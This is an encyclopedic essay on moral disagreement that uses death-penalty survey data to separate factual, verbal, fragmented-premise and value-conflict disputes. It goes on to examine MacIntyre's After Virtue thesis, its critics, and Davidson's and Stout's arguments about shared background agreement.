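# Moral disagreement: fragmented premises, value conflict, and eliciting values from many people

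## What a moral disagreement is made of

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right, good or just. It occurs within societies as well as between them, and common examples are disagreements about capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat. Philosophers have drawn conclusions from it since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with an argument by the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

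The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that so many moral disputes fail to end because people in modern societies reason from premises inherited from different moral outlooks, with no shared standard for weighing them. On another view, the parties understand one another well enough and accept the same facts, but rank the same goods differently. The two explanations call for different remedies, which matters to anyone who has to find out and record what a population values. Examining the parts of a single dispute helps to distinguish them.

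### The death penalty in premises

A *verdict* is a person's conclusion on a particular moral question, in this case whether the state should execute murderers. An *evaluative premise* is a step in an argument that says what is good, right or important, while a factual premise says what is the case. A supporter might argue like this:

1. Factual: execution deters some people from murder whom a long prison sentence would not deter.
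2. Evaluative: the state ought to protect people from murder.
3. Evaluative: death is the only fitting punishment for an especially heinous murder.
4. Standard for weighing: what the murderer deserves and the safety of future victims together count for more than the murderer's life and a small risk of error.
5. Verdict: the state should execute such murderers.

And an opponent like this:

1. Factual: courts sometimes convict innocent people, and no safeguard catches every error before an execution.
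2. Factual: courts are more likely to sentence Black people than White people to death for similar crimes.
3. Evaluative: an irreversible punishment must not fall on the innocent, or more heavily on one race.
4. Evaluative: human life is sacred, even a murderer's.
5. Standard for weighing: the sanctity of life limits what the state may do, so no amount of deterrence or desert outweighs it.
6. Verdict: the state should execute nobody.

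Most of these grounds appear in the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a review of the American research by a committee of academics and one federal judge. The opponent's appeal to sanctity is also official Catholic teaching. Pope Francis revised the Catechism in 2018 to call capital punishment inadmissible because, as Angelus News quotes in *Poll*, it is "an attack on the inviolability and dignity of the person". The weighing step is easy to leave out of such arguments, but neither verdict follows without it. Someone can accept that murderers deserve death and that the state sometimes kills the wrong person, and still not know what to conclude.

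Pollsters have asked Americans about several of these premises one at a time. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 US adults from July 2026, in which 66% favoured the penalty and 32% opposed it. Only 39% said that it deters serious crime, and 68% called it morally justified for a crime like murder. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in the *Appendix* to that survey, split the answers by verdict and by party (each party includes the independents who lean towards it):

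| Percentage who say that | All supporters | All opponents | Republican opponents | Democratic supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the death penalty deters serious crime | 50 | 17 | 33 | 38 |
| it is morally justified for a crime like murder | 90 | 26 | 38 | 86 |
| courts are equally likely to impose it on White and Black people for similar crimes | 60 | 24 | 61 | 32 |
| adequate safeguards protect the innocent | 32 | 11 | 19 | 19 |

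Only half of the death penalty's supporters say that it deters, so the rest must support it for other reasons. About a quarter of opponents think execution is morally justified for murder but oppose the penalty anyway. The survey did not ask them why, but the risk of executing innocent people and unequal sentencing are obvious possible reasons. Views on whether sentencing is racially even-handed are more closely related to party than to support for the penalty, since Republican opponents are nearly twice as likely as Democratic supporters to think it is. Views on whether execution is morally justified are closely related to support for the penalty in both parties, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because calling execution morally justified is almost the same as supporting it.

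### Four places where the parties can part

The parties may disagree about *the facts*, and evidence would end that disagreement if anyone had it. The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect. No study had accounted for the severity of the prison sentences that states impose instead. Much of the research assumed that potential murderers respond to the objective risk of execution. Even a well-informed researcher struggles to calculate that risk, since by the end of 2009 states had executed 1,188 of the 8,115 people whom American courts had sentenced to death since 1973. The committee asked for data on the whole range of punishments for murder and for research on how potential murderers perceive them. Even with both, nobody can observe what a state's homicide rate would have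 been under different laws. A purely factual disagreement can therefore last as long as any other. Resolving it may also leave people divided over whether capital punishment is right, since, as the committee pointed out, some supporters do not rely on deterrence and some opponents would still object if deterrence were proven.

They may disagree only in *the meaning of words*, such as "deter". The committee held that the relevant question is whether execution deters more than the alternative penalty would, but the statements Pew gave respondents named no alternative. One person may say that the death penalty deters because the fear of death restrains some people, while another denies it because life imprisonment would restrain the same people. Both can be right, and some unknown part of the split between 39% and 59% on that question could come from this difference in meaning. Disputes about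 polygamy may be similar, if the society that approves of it and the society that condemns it are each speaking only of their own conditions. To resolve such a disagreement, each party can restate the claim without the ambiguous word. The disagreement then either disappears or turns out to have been about something else.

A third possibility is that the parties lack *premises in common*. Suppose the opponent learned from a religious tradition that every human life is inviolable, while the supporter learned to think of punishment as a way of saving as many lives as possible. The supporter asks how many murders one murderer's inviolability is worth. To the opponent the question makes no sense, because an inviolable life can't be weighed against other lives. These are *fragmented premises*, which people have inherited from different moral outlooks and use side by side without a shared standard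 for weighing them. One person can do this alone, appealing to the sanctity of life in one argument and counting lives in the next. Further evidence about homicide won't settle the dispute. It ends if the parties come to share a standard, perhaps because they find a more basic one in both outlooks or because one of them adopts the other's way of thinking.

They may instead differ in how they *rank* considerations that both recognise. Imagine two legislators who agree that the worst murderers deserve to die and agree on how often courts convict the wrong person. One thinks a rare wrongful execution is terrible but acceptable if justice is to be done. The other would rather let every murderer live than kill one innocent person. This is *value conflict*, a disagreement in which the parties understand the same considerations and accept the same facts but rank the considerations differently. It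 ends when one of them changes their ranking. Otherwise, they can bargain, or accept a vote, which decides what the state will do without changing either ranking.

Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. Two neighbours who quarrel over an execution may disagree about deterrence, mean different things by the word, and find after an hour on the statistics that neither would have changed sides anyway. The remaining disagreement could come from fragmented premises or value conflict. An observer will have trouble telling which, because in both cases the neighbours accept the same facts and still disagree, and a survey would record the same two answers. One could ask the opponent whether her verdict would change if each execution saved a thousand lives. If she says yes, she is probably weighing the same things as the supporter but giving them different weights. If she says no, we learn little,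 because she may rank life above everything else or have no common scale for comparing the two considerations.

### Belief and attitude

C. L. Stevenson (1908–1979), an American philosopher, divided disagreement more simply, into two kinds. In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) defines *disagreement in belief* as a case where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. In a *disagreement in attitude*, they are for or against things in ways that cannot both be satisfied, and again neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchallenged. Two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude. Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of two medical researchers who agree on what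 each of two treatments would cure but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and that attitude dominates. In his main example, a union says that a company ought to pay higher wages and the company says that it ought not. They may also disagree about the cost of living or the firm's profits, but attitude determines which of these beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, and it is, because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude. Attitude also determines when the argument stops. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union drops its point about living costs, whether or not it has been settled. If the two sides agree on every fact but still want different wages, neither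 thinks the dispute is over, and they may turn to arbitration or rhetoric.

Stevenson therefore concluded that science can end a moral dispute only so far as shared beliefs produce shared attitudes, and nothing guarantees that they will. Differences in temperament, early training or social position might keep two people apart even if both had all the facts and reasoned perfectly. He declined to say how often this happens. Philosophers now call a disagreement that would survive such conditions *radical*. Whether many actual disagreements are radical is largely an empirical question.

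In Stevenson's scheme, disagreement about facts is disagreement in belief, and value conflict is disagreement in attitude. Verbal disputes are harder to classify. Stevenson granted that moral words are ambiguous and that opponents often use them in different senses, but he thought the resulting arguments were seldom empty, because one side still praises what the other condemns. The scheme also doesn't distinguish fragmented premises from value conflict. Two people who share no standard for weighing considerations will disagree in attitude, and so will two people who share all their considerations but rank them differently. This makes the scheme poorly suited to testing MacIntyre's claim.

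Philosophers also disagree about what is in conflict in a moral dispute. Suppose Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. For a moral realist, who holds that there are objective moral truths, they have incompatible beliefs about a single claim, as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. A relativist holds that the truth of moral claims depends on the standards of a person or group. In the crudest version, Jane reports that she disapproves of eating meat and Eric reports that he does not, so both speak truly and the disagreement vanishes, which most philosophers count against the theory. More careful relativists say that the conflict is between Jane's and Eric's attitudes, or that both are judging one claim whose truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. Non-cognitivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs and describe a clash of attitudes, much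 as Stevenson did. In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find it puzzling that people whose moral judgements differ should count as disagreeing if those judgements resemble desires. Stevenson's clause about neither side being content to leave the other alone is one attempt at an answer. The four-way division does not depend on which theory is right, because all these theorists can accept much the same list of typical moral disputes and agree that conflicting beliefs about facts often cause them, though a realist will add that a ranking of values can be mistaken.

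### Two senses of "incommensurable"

Writers on this subject often call rival values incommensurable, a word with at least two senses that are easy to confuse. Things are incommensurable if they lack a common measure, but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, finds that philosophers have used the term for various loosely related ideas, which she sorts into two clusters. One comes from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend and concerns rival theories. MacIntyre's use is closer to that one. *Incommensurable premises*, in his sense, are rival premises that the parties have no shared standard for weighing.

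The other sense concerns whether options or goods can be placed on a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the term for the absence of either a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one thing is than another, or an ordinal scale, which only puts them in order. Lacking a cardinal scale is common and fairly harmless. The encyclopedia notes that one can correctly judge one thing better than another without being able to measure by how much. Lacking an ordinal scale is the stronger failure, because two options then cannot be ranked at all. Neither is better, and they are not equally good. Suppose a legislature can pay for counselling for victims' families or for a review of old convictions, and neither seems the better use of the money. If the two were exactly equal, adding a few dollars to the counselling budget should make counselling the better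 option, but it does not seem to.

Either sense can hold without the other. A legislator with one settled moral outlook may be unable to rank two options. The supporter and the opponent of the death penalty may each rank every punishment and still share no standard for deciding between their rankings.

### Collecting, combining and writing down values

*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what people value, such as a vote, survey, interview or discussion. The choice of procedure can change the answer. Oliphant and Cerda report that when Pew ran telephone and online surveys on the death penalty at nearly the same times in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. In August 2020, it was 52% by telephone and 65% online. The gap was wider among Democrats (12 to 17 points) than among Republicans (5 to 9), so the method also changed how far apart the parties seemed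 to be.

*Aggregation* is a rule that turns many people's judgements or rankings into a single collective one, as majority rule would turn Pew's 66% into a collective yes. *Specification* means writing values down precisely enough to guide an institution or a machine. A court can't apply "the worst murderers deserve death" until somebody has said which murders are the worst and how sure of guilt a jury must be.

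None of these steps proves that the values collected are the right ones, because a survey only shows what people's attitudes are. Stevenson made this point against philosophers who define "good" as whatever most people would approve of if they knew all about it. Under that definition, a well-informed vote would prove conclusively what is good, and anyone who doubted the majority's judgement would automatically be wrong.

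How a collector should use that fact depends on the disagreement behind it. If respondents differ over deterrence, averaging their guesses is a bad substitute for the research the committee asked for. If they understand "deter" differently, the question needs rewriting. If they rank the same considerations differently, a vote or a compromise at least combines answers about the same things. Fragmented premises are harder to notice and to handle. A questionnaire that asks everyone to score the sanctity of life from one to ten will get a number even from a respondent who does not believe that life can be scored, and the average will include that number.

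## MacIntyre's argument that modern moral premises are fragments

MacIntyre (1929–2025) was born in Glasgow and spent two decades in Marxist organisations before he turned to Aristotle, and later to Thomas Aquinas. He set out his account of moral disagreement in *After Virtue* (1981). Malik (2014), in *the unravelling of morality*, sees the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's influence throughout the book. In 1958 Anscombe had suggested that contemporary moral theories had no foundation and that the phrases they used, such as "morally ought", had no meaning. MacIntyre wanted to explain how people had come to speak this way, and he began with an imaginary catastrophe.

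### A science in pieces

MacIntyre imagines a world in which the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn down laboratories, kill physicists and destroy books and instruments, and a political movement abolishes science teaching. Later generations try to revive science but have only remnants, such as single pages from articles and descriptions of experiments without the theories that gave them significance. They argue about the merits of relativity and of phlogiston, a discarded eighteenth-century theory of combustion, and children memorise what is left of the periodic table. People use words such as "mass" in sentences that sound right, but they have lost most of the beliefs that gave the words their meaning. Choosing between theories therefore looks arbitrary. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study guide, traces the story to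 Walter M. Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1960).

MacIntyre's hypothesis is that moral language is in the same condition. People still use the key expressions, but they have largely lost their understanding of morality. He thought that philosophers who only analyse how people now speak would never notice, because the talk in the imaginary world follows rules too. One would have to know the history. His argument runs roughly as follows:

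1. Public moral debates in modern societies do not end, and nobody seems to know a rational way to end them.
2. The rival arguments are valid, or need only small repairs to become valid, so the disagreement lies in their premises.
3. The premises use different kinds of evaluative concept, and modern societies have no established way to weigh one kind against another.
4. The parties nevertheless appeal to standards that are supposed to hold for everyone, whatever anyone happens to want.
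5. The concepts come from older outlooks that once justified them, and an account of what human beings are for was central to that justification.
6. Modern thinkers gave up that account, and their attempts to justify morality without it failed.
7. So modern moral premises are fragments, and the debates do not end because the parties have no shared standard for weighing one fragment against another.

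The last step is an inference to the best explanation, so someone could accept the first six claims and still think moral debates go on for some other reason.

### War, abortion and private schools

MacIntyre supports the first four claims with three debates, setting out the rival arguments in each and suggesting where their main ideas came from.

| Debate | Argument | Verdict | Intellectual ancestry, according to MacIntyre |
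| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War | A just war must do more good than harm and must spare the innocent. In modern war nobody can predict escalation or reliably separate soldiers from civilians. | No modern war is just, and everyone should be a pacifist. | Aristotle on justice |
| War | Only the threat of war deters aggressors, so a country that wants peace must be ready to fight. | States should arm, and should be willing to risk nuclear war. | Machiavelli, through Clausewitz and Bismarck |
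| War | Wars between great powers only destroy, but wars of liberation remove the oppression that keeps people from happiness. | Wars of liberation are justified. | Marx and, before him, Fichte |
| Abortion | People have rights over their own bodies, and an early embryo is part of the mother's body. | Abortion is permissible and the law should allow it. | Locke |
| Abortion | I cannot will that my mother had aborted me, so I cannot consistently deny others the life I claim for myself. | Abortion is generally wrong, though the law need not forbid it. | Kant |
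| Abortion | Murder is the taking of innocent life, and an embryo is an innocent individual. | Abortion is wrong and the law should forbid it. | Aquinas |
| Private medicine and schooling | Justice requires an equal opportunity to develop one's talents, and so equal access to health care and education. | The state should provide both and abolish private provision. | Rousseau and T. H. Green |
| Private medicine and schooling | People have a right to take on only the obligations they choose, so doctors, patients, teachers and parents must be free to deal on their own terms. | Private provision should stay, and the state should stop licensing it. | Adam Smith |

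MacIntyre finds *incommensurable premises* in all three debates. In the debate about war, appeals to justice and innocence conflict with appeals to success and survival. In the debate about abortion, rights conflict with universalizability, the requirement that people accept for everyone the rule they apply to themselves. In the debate about schools and medicine, equality conflicts with liberty. Each party can reason back from its verdict to its premises, but the reasoning stops there, leaving only assertion and counter-assertion. MacIntyre thinks this explains why moral debate is so shrill. People who have no reason to offer that could move their opponents may suspect that they had no good reason for their own position, and become defensive.

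The arguments also have an *impersonal form*. If someone asks why they should do something, the answer "because I want you to" gives them a reason only if the speaker has some authority over them or they care about what the speaker wants. The answer "because it is your duty" is meant to give them a reason no matter who says it. So the parties present themselves as reasoning from a common standard, although each doubts that reasoning will move the other.

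Their premises have *mixed historical origins*, as the last column of the table suggests. MacIntyre added that words such as "virtue", "justice" and "ought" changed meaning as they passed from one setting to another. Aristotle's idea of justice was part of a view of what a city and its citizens were for, and a modern speaker may use the word without knowing that view existed.

### What moral rules were for

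The fifth and sixth claims are historical. According to MacIntyre, the morality that Europeans inherited from Aristotle and Christianity had three parts: a description of people as they happen to be, a description of people as they could be if they achieved the end (in Greek, *telos*) proper to human nature, and the moral rules and virtues that would move them from the first condition to the second.

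On this view, facts about a person could support conclusions about how that person ought to live. MacIntyre compared human beings to watches. If a watch keeps poor time and is too heavy to carry, we can conclude that it is a bad watch, because we know what a watch is for. If human beings also have a purpose, we can judge a human life in a similar way.

He dates the collapse of this scheme to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Protestant theologians held that human reason was too corrupt to grasp our true end, and the new mechanical science had no place for purposes in nature. Enlightenment philosophers therefore had only two of the three parts left, most of the traditional rules and a description of human nature as it is, and they tried to derive the rules from the description. MacIntyre thinks this was bound to fail because the rules were supposed to correct human nature as it is.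 Diderot and Hume appealed to human desires, but desires conflict and somebody has to decide which ones to follow. Kant appealed to reason, but MacIntyre objects that some trivial and even immoral rules pass Kant's test of whether one could will that everyone follow them. Kierkegaard based morality on a choice that no reason could support.

MacIntyre described the most familiar modern moral concepts as replacements for what was lost, and he called two of them, *utility* and *natural rights*, fictions. Utility was supposed to provide a single measure of happiness, but people enjoy too many different things for any sum to include them all. Natural rights were supposed to belong to everyone regardless of law or custom, but he thought every attempt to show that they exist had failed. Meléndez, in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, counts MacIntyre's comparison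 with taboo in Polynesia among the most powerful illustrations of the thesis. The taboo rules made sense while people held the beliefs that surrounded them, but looked like arbitrary prohibitions once people had forgotten those beliefs.

### Emotivism and the use of moral words

*Emotivism* is the theory that moral judgements express the speaker's feelings or attitudes and try to produce similar ones in the hearer. Stevenson, who separated disagreement in attitude from disagreement in belief, was one of its leading defenders. Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, traces the theory to Cambridge and the philosopher G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) treated goodness as a simple property that we detect by intuition. Twenty years later C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards replied that "good", in Moore's sense, stands for nothing and only expresses an attitude. C. D. Broad summarised this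 view in 1934, suggesting that to call an act of self-sacrifice good might be to describe the act and then add "Hurrah!".

MacIntyre rejected emotivism as a theory of what moral words mean. If moral judgements express approval, we need to know which kind, since people also approve of wines and haircuts. Answering "moral approval" is circular. He also argued that emotivists confuse what a sentence means with how someone uses it. An angry teacher who shouts "seven times seven is forty-nine!" at a careless pupil is venting a feeling, but the sentence is still about arithmetic.

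He nevertheless thought that emotivists had accurately described how the people around them *used* moral words. His evidence includes the economist John Maynard Keynes's memories of Moore's circle, which Mahon quotes. Keynes recalled that the person who sounded most certain usually won the argument. Moore would gasp in disbelief, Lytton Strachey would keep a grim silence and Lowes Dickinson would shrug. They believed they were detecting a property called goodness, but MacIntyre thought they were expressing their preferences. He thought the whole culture had since come to use moral words this way. In his view, "you ought to do this" still means that there is a reason that holds for anyone, but speakers use it to get their own way.

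A memoir of one Cambridge circle seems too little evidence for so broad a conclusion. MacIntyre himself remarked in an earlier book that Moore's values were those of a protected leisure. A union negotiator or a parish priest might use the word "ought" quite differently. The separation of meaning from use also both helps and limits his argument. If a teacher can shout a true sentence in anger, a politician can use a true moral claim to manipulate people, and the manipulation would not show that the claim lacked a justification. To show that, MacIntyre needs his history of failed justifications.

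### From endless debate to fragments

Moral debates may fail to end simply because morality is difficult and people differ. Chappell (2008) raised this objection to MacIntyre in *Utopias and the Art of the Possible*. Following the philosopher Stephen Mulhall, Chappell asked why moral disagreement should need any special explanation when we should expect it. Chappell mentioned the assemblies of classical Athens and revolutionary France, and asked when moral debate had ever been different.

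In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, a reply to several critics in *Analyse & Kritik*, MacIntyre (2008) answered Chappell that he had himself written about moral conflict in Athens and had never claimed that earlier societies agreed. In his view, modern disagreement is distinctive because it is paradoxical. People argue as if an impersonal standard could settle the matter, but they plainly have no hope of changing their opponents' minds by rational argument, and so they seem to concede that there is no such standard.

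He then corrected his explanation of the paradox. In *After Virtue* he had tried to keep his metaphysical commitments to a minimum, so he had said too little about what modern people had lost. He now thought he should have argued that human beings, like plants and other animals, have an end by nature, and that questions about how to act have true answers only because humans have such an end. Without the idea of an end, he thought, moral judgements still look like claims that could be true or false, but they only express attitudes.

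This is a better argument than an appeal to endless debate, but the paradox doesn't seem to be peculiar to modern societies. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates observes that people can settle disagreements about numbers by counting and about weights by using scales, whereas disagreements about what is just or good make them enemies. In the *Crito* he says that one must never return a wrong for a wrong, that few people will ever believe this, and that those who do share no common ground with those who don't. Yet he had no doubt that he was right. Similarly, a juror who gives up on persuading another juror does not usually conclude that there is no fact about who committed the crime. People can despair of persuading their opponents because they think them stubborn or self-interested.

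MacIntyre's correction also makes his explanation harder to accept. A reader who doubts that human beings have a natural end could still take *After Virtue* as a history of how that belief disappeared and what followed. But to accept the 2008 version, the reader must think the belief was true.

Meléndez raises a difficulty from within MacIntyre's book. MacIntyre describes Athens in the fifth century BC in much the same words as the modern world, as a place of incoherent moral language and "rival and incompatible demands". But the Athenians had not lost the idea that human life has an end, and Aristotle had not yet been born, so such disagreement can arise without that loss. In his later work, MacIntyre traced the Athenian conflict to two competing sets of goods, those of winning contests and those of cooperating as citizens. People could therefore share a belief in ends and still disagree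 deeply about which ends to pursue. Meléndez concludes that MacIntyre's real complaint is about how modern people handle disagreement, because they have thrown away a framework within which earlier people could sometimes restore agreement.

Value conflict would also produce endless debate. Two parents might argue about private schools even though both think that children should have equal chances in life and that families should be free to choose, and both accept the same research on what private schools do to state schools. If one puts equality first and the other liberty, they could argue for decades without either relying on a fragmented premise. MacIntyre's premises about equality and liberty look incommensurable partly because he assigns them to different speakers who each mention only one, whereas real people usually recognise both.

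Moral concepts from different traditions can still form a consistent outlook, just as an engineer can use Greek geometry with Indian numerals. Somebody could take rights from Locke and universalizability from Kant and combine them, with a clear rule for cases where they conflict. To show that modern moral premises are fragments, MacIntyre has to show that people use them without such a rule. The premises' mixed origins make this more likely but can't establish it.

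Some of the disagreement in his examples is about facts. The pacifist assumes that nobody can predict how a modern war will escalate, while the supporter of deterrence assumes that arming prevents wars. Both want peace, so evidence that deterrence usually works, or usually fails, would make one of their arguments much weaker. The argument about an embryo also depends on whether it is part of the mother's body or a separate individual, which is partly a question of biology and partly a question of how to classify what biologists describe.

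Critics have been hardest on MacIntyre's history. Chappell blames it for much of what he finds incredible in MacIntyre's project. Morgan (2008), in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Identity and Moral Cacophany*, argues that MacIntyre greatly exaggerates the power of philosophers to shape individuals and cultures. Few people in eighteenth-century Europe read Kant, and it isn't clear how his failure to justify morality would have damaged theirs. MacIntyre conceded that he had seemed to confuse the history of philosophy with the history of how people live. He now claimed only that philosophers had expressed a change that was happening anyway, as family and religious ties weakened and labour markets changed. He admitted that nobody had yet written a history that connected these things.

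Meléndez also points out that many of the people who gave up the idea of a human end felt liberated and had arguments for giving it up. *After Virtue* leaves out almost all of those arguments, so the change looks like an accident, much like the riots in the story about science.

MacIntyre wrote that his hypothesis would certainly be false if it had seemed plausible from the start, because it implies that almost nobody recognises the condition they are in. People would doubt the hypothesis whether or not it were true, so their doubts are weak evidence either way.

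None of these objections shows that MacIntyre was wrong about any particular debate. Some people probably do change standards from one debate to the next and can't say how the standards fit together. But his examples don't show how common such people are, because he wrote them himself, with each argument in a pure form. One would have to listen to people argue to find out.

### How one tradition can defeat another

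At the end of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre concluded that liberal individualists still had no coherent defence of their outlook, while Aristotle's could be restated in a way that would make moral commitments intelligible again. He admitted that his argument was incomplete because it presupposed an account of rationality he had not yet given. Meléndez explains that this gap is serious because MacIntyre's case for Aristotle is historical, and many of his opponents don't accept that a historical narrative can show a moral theory to be true. He would first have to persuade them to accept his idea of a good argument.

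He tried to fill this gap in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He defined a *tradition* as an argument carried on over generations about the goods and standards that a community lives by. Disagreement is part of a tradition, and one whose members have stopped arguing is dying. He held that all reasoning takes place within some tradition and that there are no neutral standards outside them. He also argued that a tradition can fail by its own standards. This was his reply to the objection that his view is relativist, making each tradition correct by its own standards and leaving nobody a way to choose between them.

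He had worked out the main idea in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*, an essay of 1977 that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* treats as the start of his mature work. An *epistemological crisis* is a period in which a tradition stops making progress by its own standards. One tradition can then defeat another as follows:

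1. The members of a tradition share standards for what counts as a good answer, and a list of problems they have yet to solve.
2. They get stuck. Rival answers multiply, and their usual methods either fail to decide between them or turn up new contradictions.
3. They look for new ideas that would solve the problems and explain why the tradition had got stuck. The ideas must also preserve enough of its central beliefs for it to remain the same tradition.
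4. If they find none, some of them may study a rival tradition. They have to learn it from the inside, much as a child learns a first language, until they can argue as its members do.
5. In the rival they find an explanation of why their own tradition failed at just the points where it did. Their own tradition could not have provided this explanation, and the rival does not fail in the same way.
6. They had wanted such an explanation by their own standards. So by those standards they have good reason to think the rival superior.

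Nobody has to judge the two traditions from a neutral position. The people who decide are members of the losing side.

MacIntyre took his model from the history of science. In the 1977 essay he argued that Galileo's work was superior to that of his predecessors because it explained which parts of earlier astronomy and mechanics had worked, which had not, and why. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* the main moral example is Aquinas, who knew both the Christian tradition of Augustine and the philosophy of Aristotle from the inside, and built a system meant to solve problems neither could solve alone. MacIntyre came to think that Aquinas had improved on Aristotle, and he called himself a Thomist (a follower of Aquinas) from 1984.

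For a moral example, suppose a community judges punishments only by how many lives they save. Its members keep meeting cases where they can't accept the answer this gives, such as hanging an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill ten people. Each amendment they propose creates new problems. Then some of them study a tradition that treats punishment as a response to wrongdoing. They come to think that they had been relying on the idea of desert all along without admitting it, and that this was why their amendments failed. They would then have a reason to change their minds that came from their own difficulties.

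But a determined member of that community could accept the hanging. MacIntyre recognized this problem in a postscript to the second edition of *After Virtue*, where he wrote that analytic argument can't settle a dispute when each side is willing to "pay the price necessary to secure coherence and consistency". He expected the historical record to help where such argument fails, because a consistent theory can still have a poor record of dealing with its rivals. Yet people who disagree about desert will probably also disagree about what counts as a failure. Astronomers of every school wanted to predict the positions of the planets and could check their predictions by looking, but moral traditions have no shared aim or test quite like that.

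### Who could reconcile the fragments

MacIntyre's later theory allows for reconciliation, but only between traditions. A fragment such as "life is sacred" can't fail by its own standards because it has none. To find out whether the claim withstands criticism, someone has to put it back into a body of thought that explains why life is sacred and what follows when two lives are at stake. That body of thought can then do better or worse than its rivals.

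MacIntyre also changed his mind about liberalism. *After Virtue* treats it mostly as a failed attempt to do without tradition. By 1988 he thought that liberalism had itself become a tradition, with its own texts, institutions and standards of argument. A liberal who appeals to rights may therefore be reasoning from premises that belong together, as a Thomist does when appealing to natural law. A dispute between them would still be hard to resolve, but it would be between two developed outlooks rather than between fragments. In principle, Aristotle and Aquinas could lose such a dispute. MacIntyre claimed only that Aristotle's was "the best theory so far", and he said that even this claim needed a full defence.

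In the 1988 book, MacIntyre described people who belong to no tradition as living in "a state of intellectual and moral destitution". They can't go through an epistemological crisis, because they have no settled standards by which their beliefs could fail. They may come across a tradition and recognise themselves in what it teaches about human life, but this is more like a conversion than the outcome of an argument.

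MacIntyre was less bleak in his 2008 reply, where he wrote that modern people move between two kinds of role. They act on their individual preferences as consumers, job-seekers and voters, but in families, workplaces and neighbourhoods they still have to ask how to work together and what goods they share. So most of them have some practice in reasoning about common goods, even if they have never heard of Aristotle, but they lack the opportunity to do it politically. MacIntyre complained that ordinary citizens have no say over the options they vote on, that there are no places where everyone can debate those options, and that schools don't prepare children for such debate.

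Anyone who does take part must spend years learning to think as their opponents do, though Jeffrey Stout, drawing on Donald Davidson's work on translation, has disputed MacIntyre's account of how far apart the two sides are to begin with. The losing side gets no compromise. A defender of abortion who becomes convinced that Aquinas was right has to revise both her views on abortion and her idea of what counts as a good reason, and she may have to give up beliefs she valued. The dispute may also never be settled, because two traditions can each remain in good order by their own standards for centuries, and under MacIntyre's theory neither side then has a reason to give way.

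Meanwhile, the people in these traditions live under the same laws. Chappell argued that MacIntyre has no credible alternative to the liberal way of handling this, because his only believable proposals are ones liberals could accept. MacIntyre could answer that liberal institutions are not neutral, since they make the shared deliberation he wanted harder. That may be true, but a legislature still has to decide what to do about abortion before Thomists and liberals have settled their disagreement.

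## How much common ground people in dispute still have

Thomists and liberals can argue about abortion only because each side understands the other. Both know what an embryo is, and both think that killing an innocent adult is normally murder. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that every disagreement depends on a large body of agreement. If he was right, modern moral premises can't be quite as disconnected as MacIntyre suggested. But people could agree about almost everything and still disagree about whatever would settle their dispute.

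### Davidson on ketches and yawls

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues against the idea that people in different cultures or periods might think in ways that nobody could translate into another language. In one example, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats. Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can choose between these explanations only because you assume that he sees the same boat as you and has mostly ordinary beliefs about boats.

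Davidson thought that all interpretation works like this:

1. To know what someone's words mean, we must know a good deal about what they believe. To know in any detail what they believe, we must understand their words.
2. An interpreter who starts with neither can only begin by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson called this assumption charity, and he thought we have no choice about making it.
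3. An interpreter who seemed to find a speaker wrong about nearly everything would have better reason to suspect the translation.
4. So we can identify a particular error or disagreement only against a background of agreement.

This applies to moral words too. If a visitor called it "cruel" to feed a baby or lend someone an umbrella, and never called torture cruel, we would conclude that she meant something else by the word. Two people who disagree about whether execution is cruel must therefore agree about many other cases of cruelty.

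The argument leaves plenty of room for conflict. Davidson wrote that charity is meant to make disagreement meaningful and can't eliminate it. He accepted that translation can fail in places, as long as enough of it succeeds to show where the failures are. He also thought that nothing forces us to say whether a remaining difference lies in people's concepts or in their beliefs. An observer may be unable to tell whether two people differ over what "murder" means or over which acts are murders. And since most of the beliefs that speakers must share are about things like boats, babies and the weather, the moral beliefs they must share could be fairly few.

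### Stout's list of things everyone believes

In *Ethics after Babel* (1988), the philosopher of religion Jeffrey Stout used Davidson's argument against MacIntyre. As Quirk explains in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Stout reasoned that people who understand one another already agree about a great deal, so no dispute between them is hopeless in principle. If one of them lacks a concept that the other relies on, she can learn it and add it to her own. Stout called this *moral bricolage*, from the French word for making things out of odds and ends. Rowland Jones (2011), in *Doing God in Public*, quotes Stout's view that MacIntyre underestimates how much people in modern society agree about the good, and overestimates how much they need to agree to reason together.

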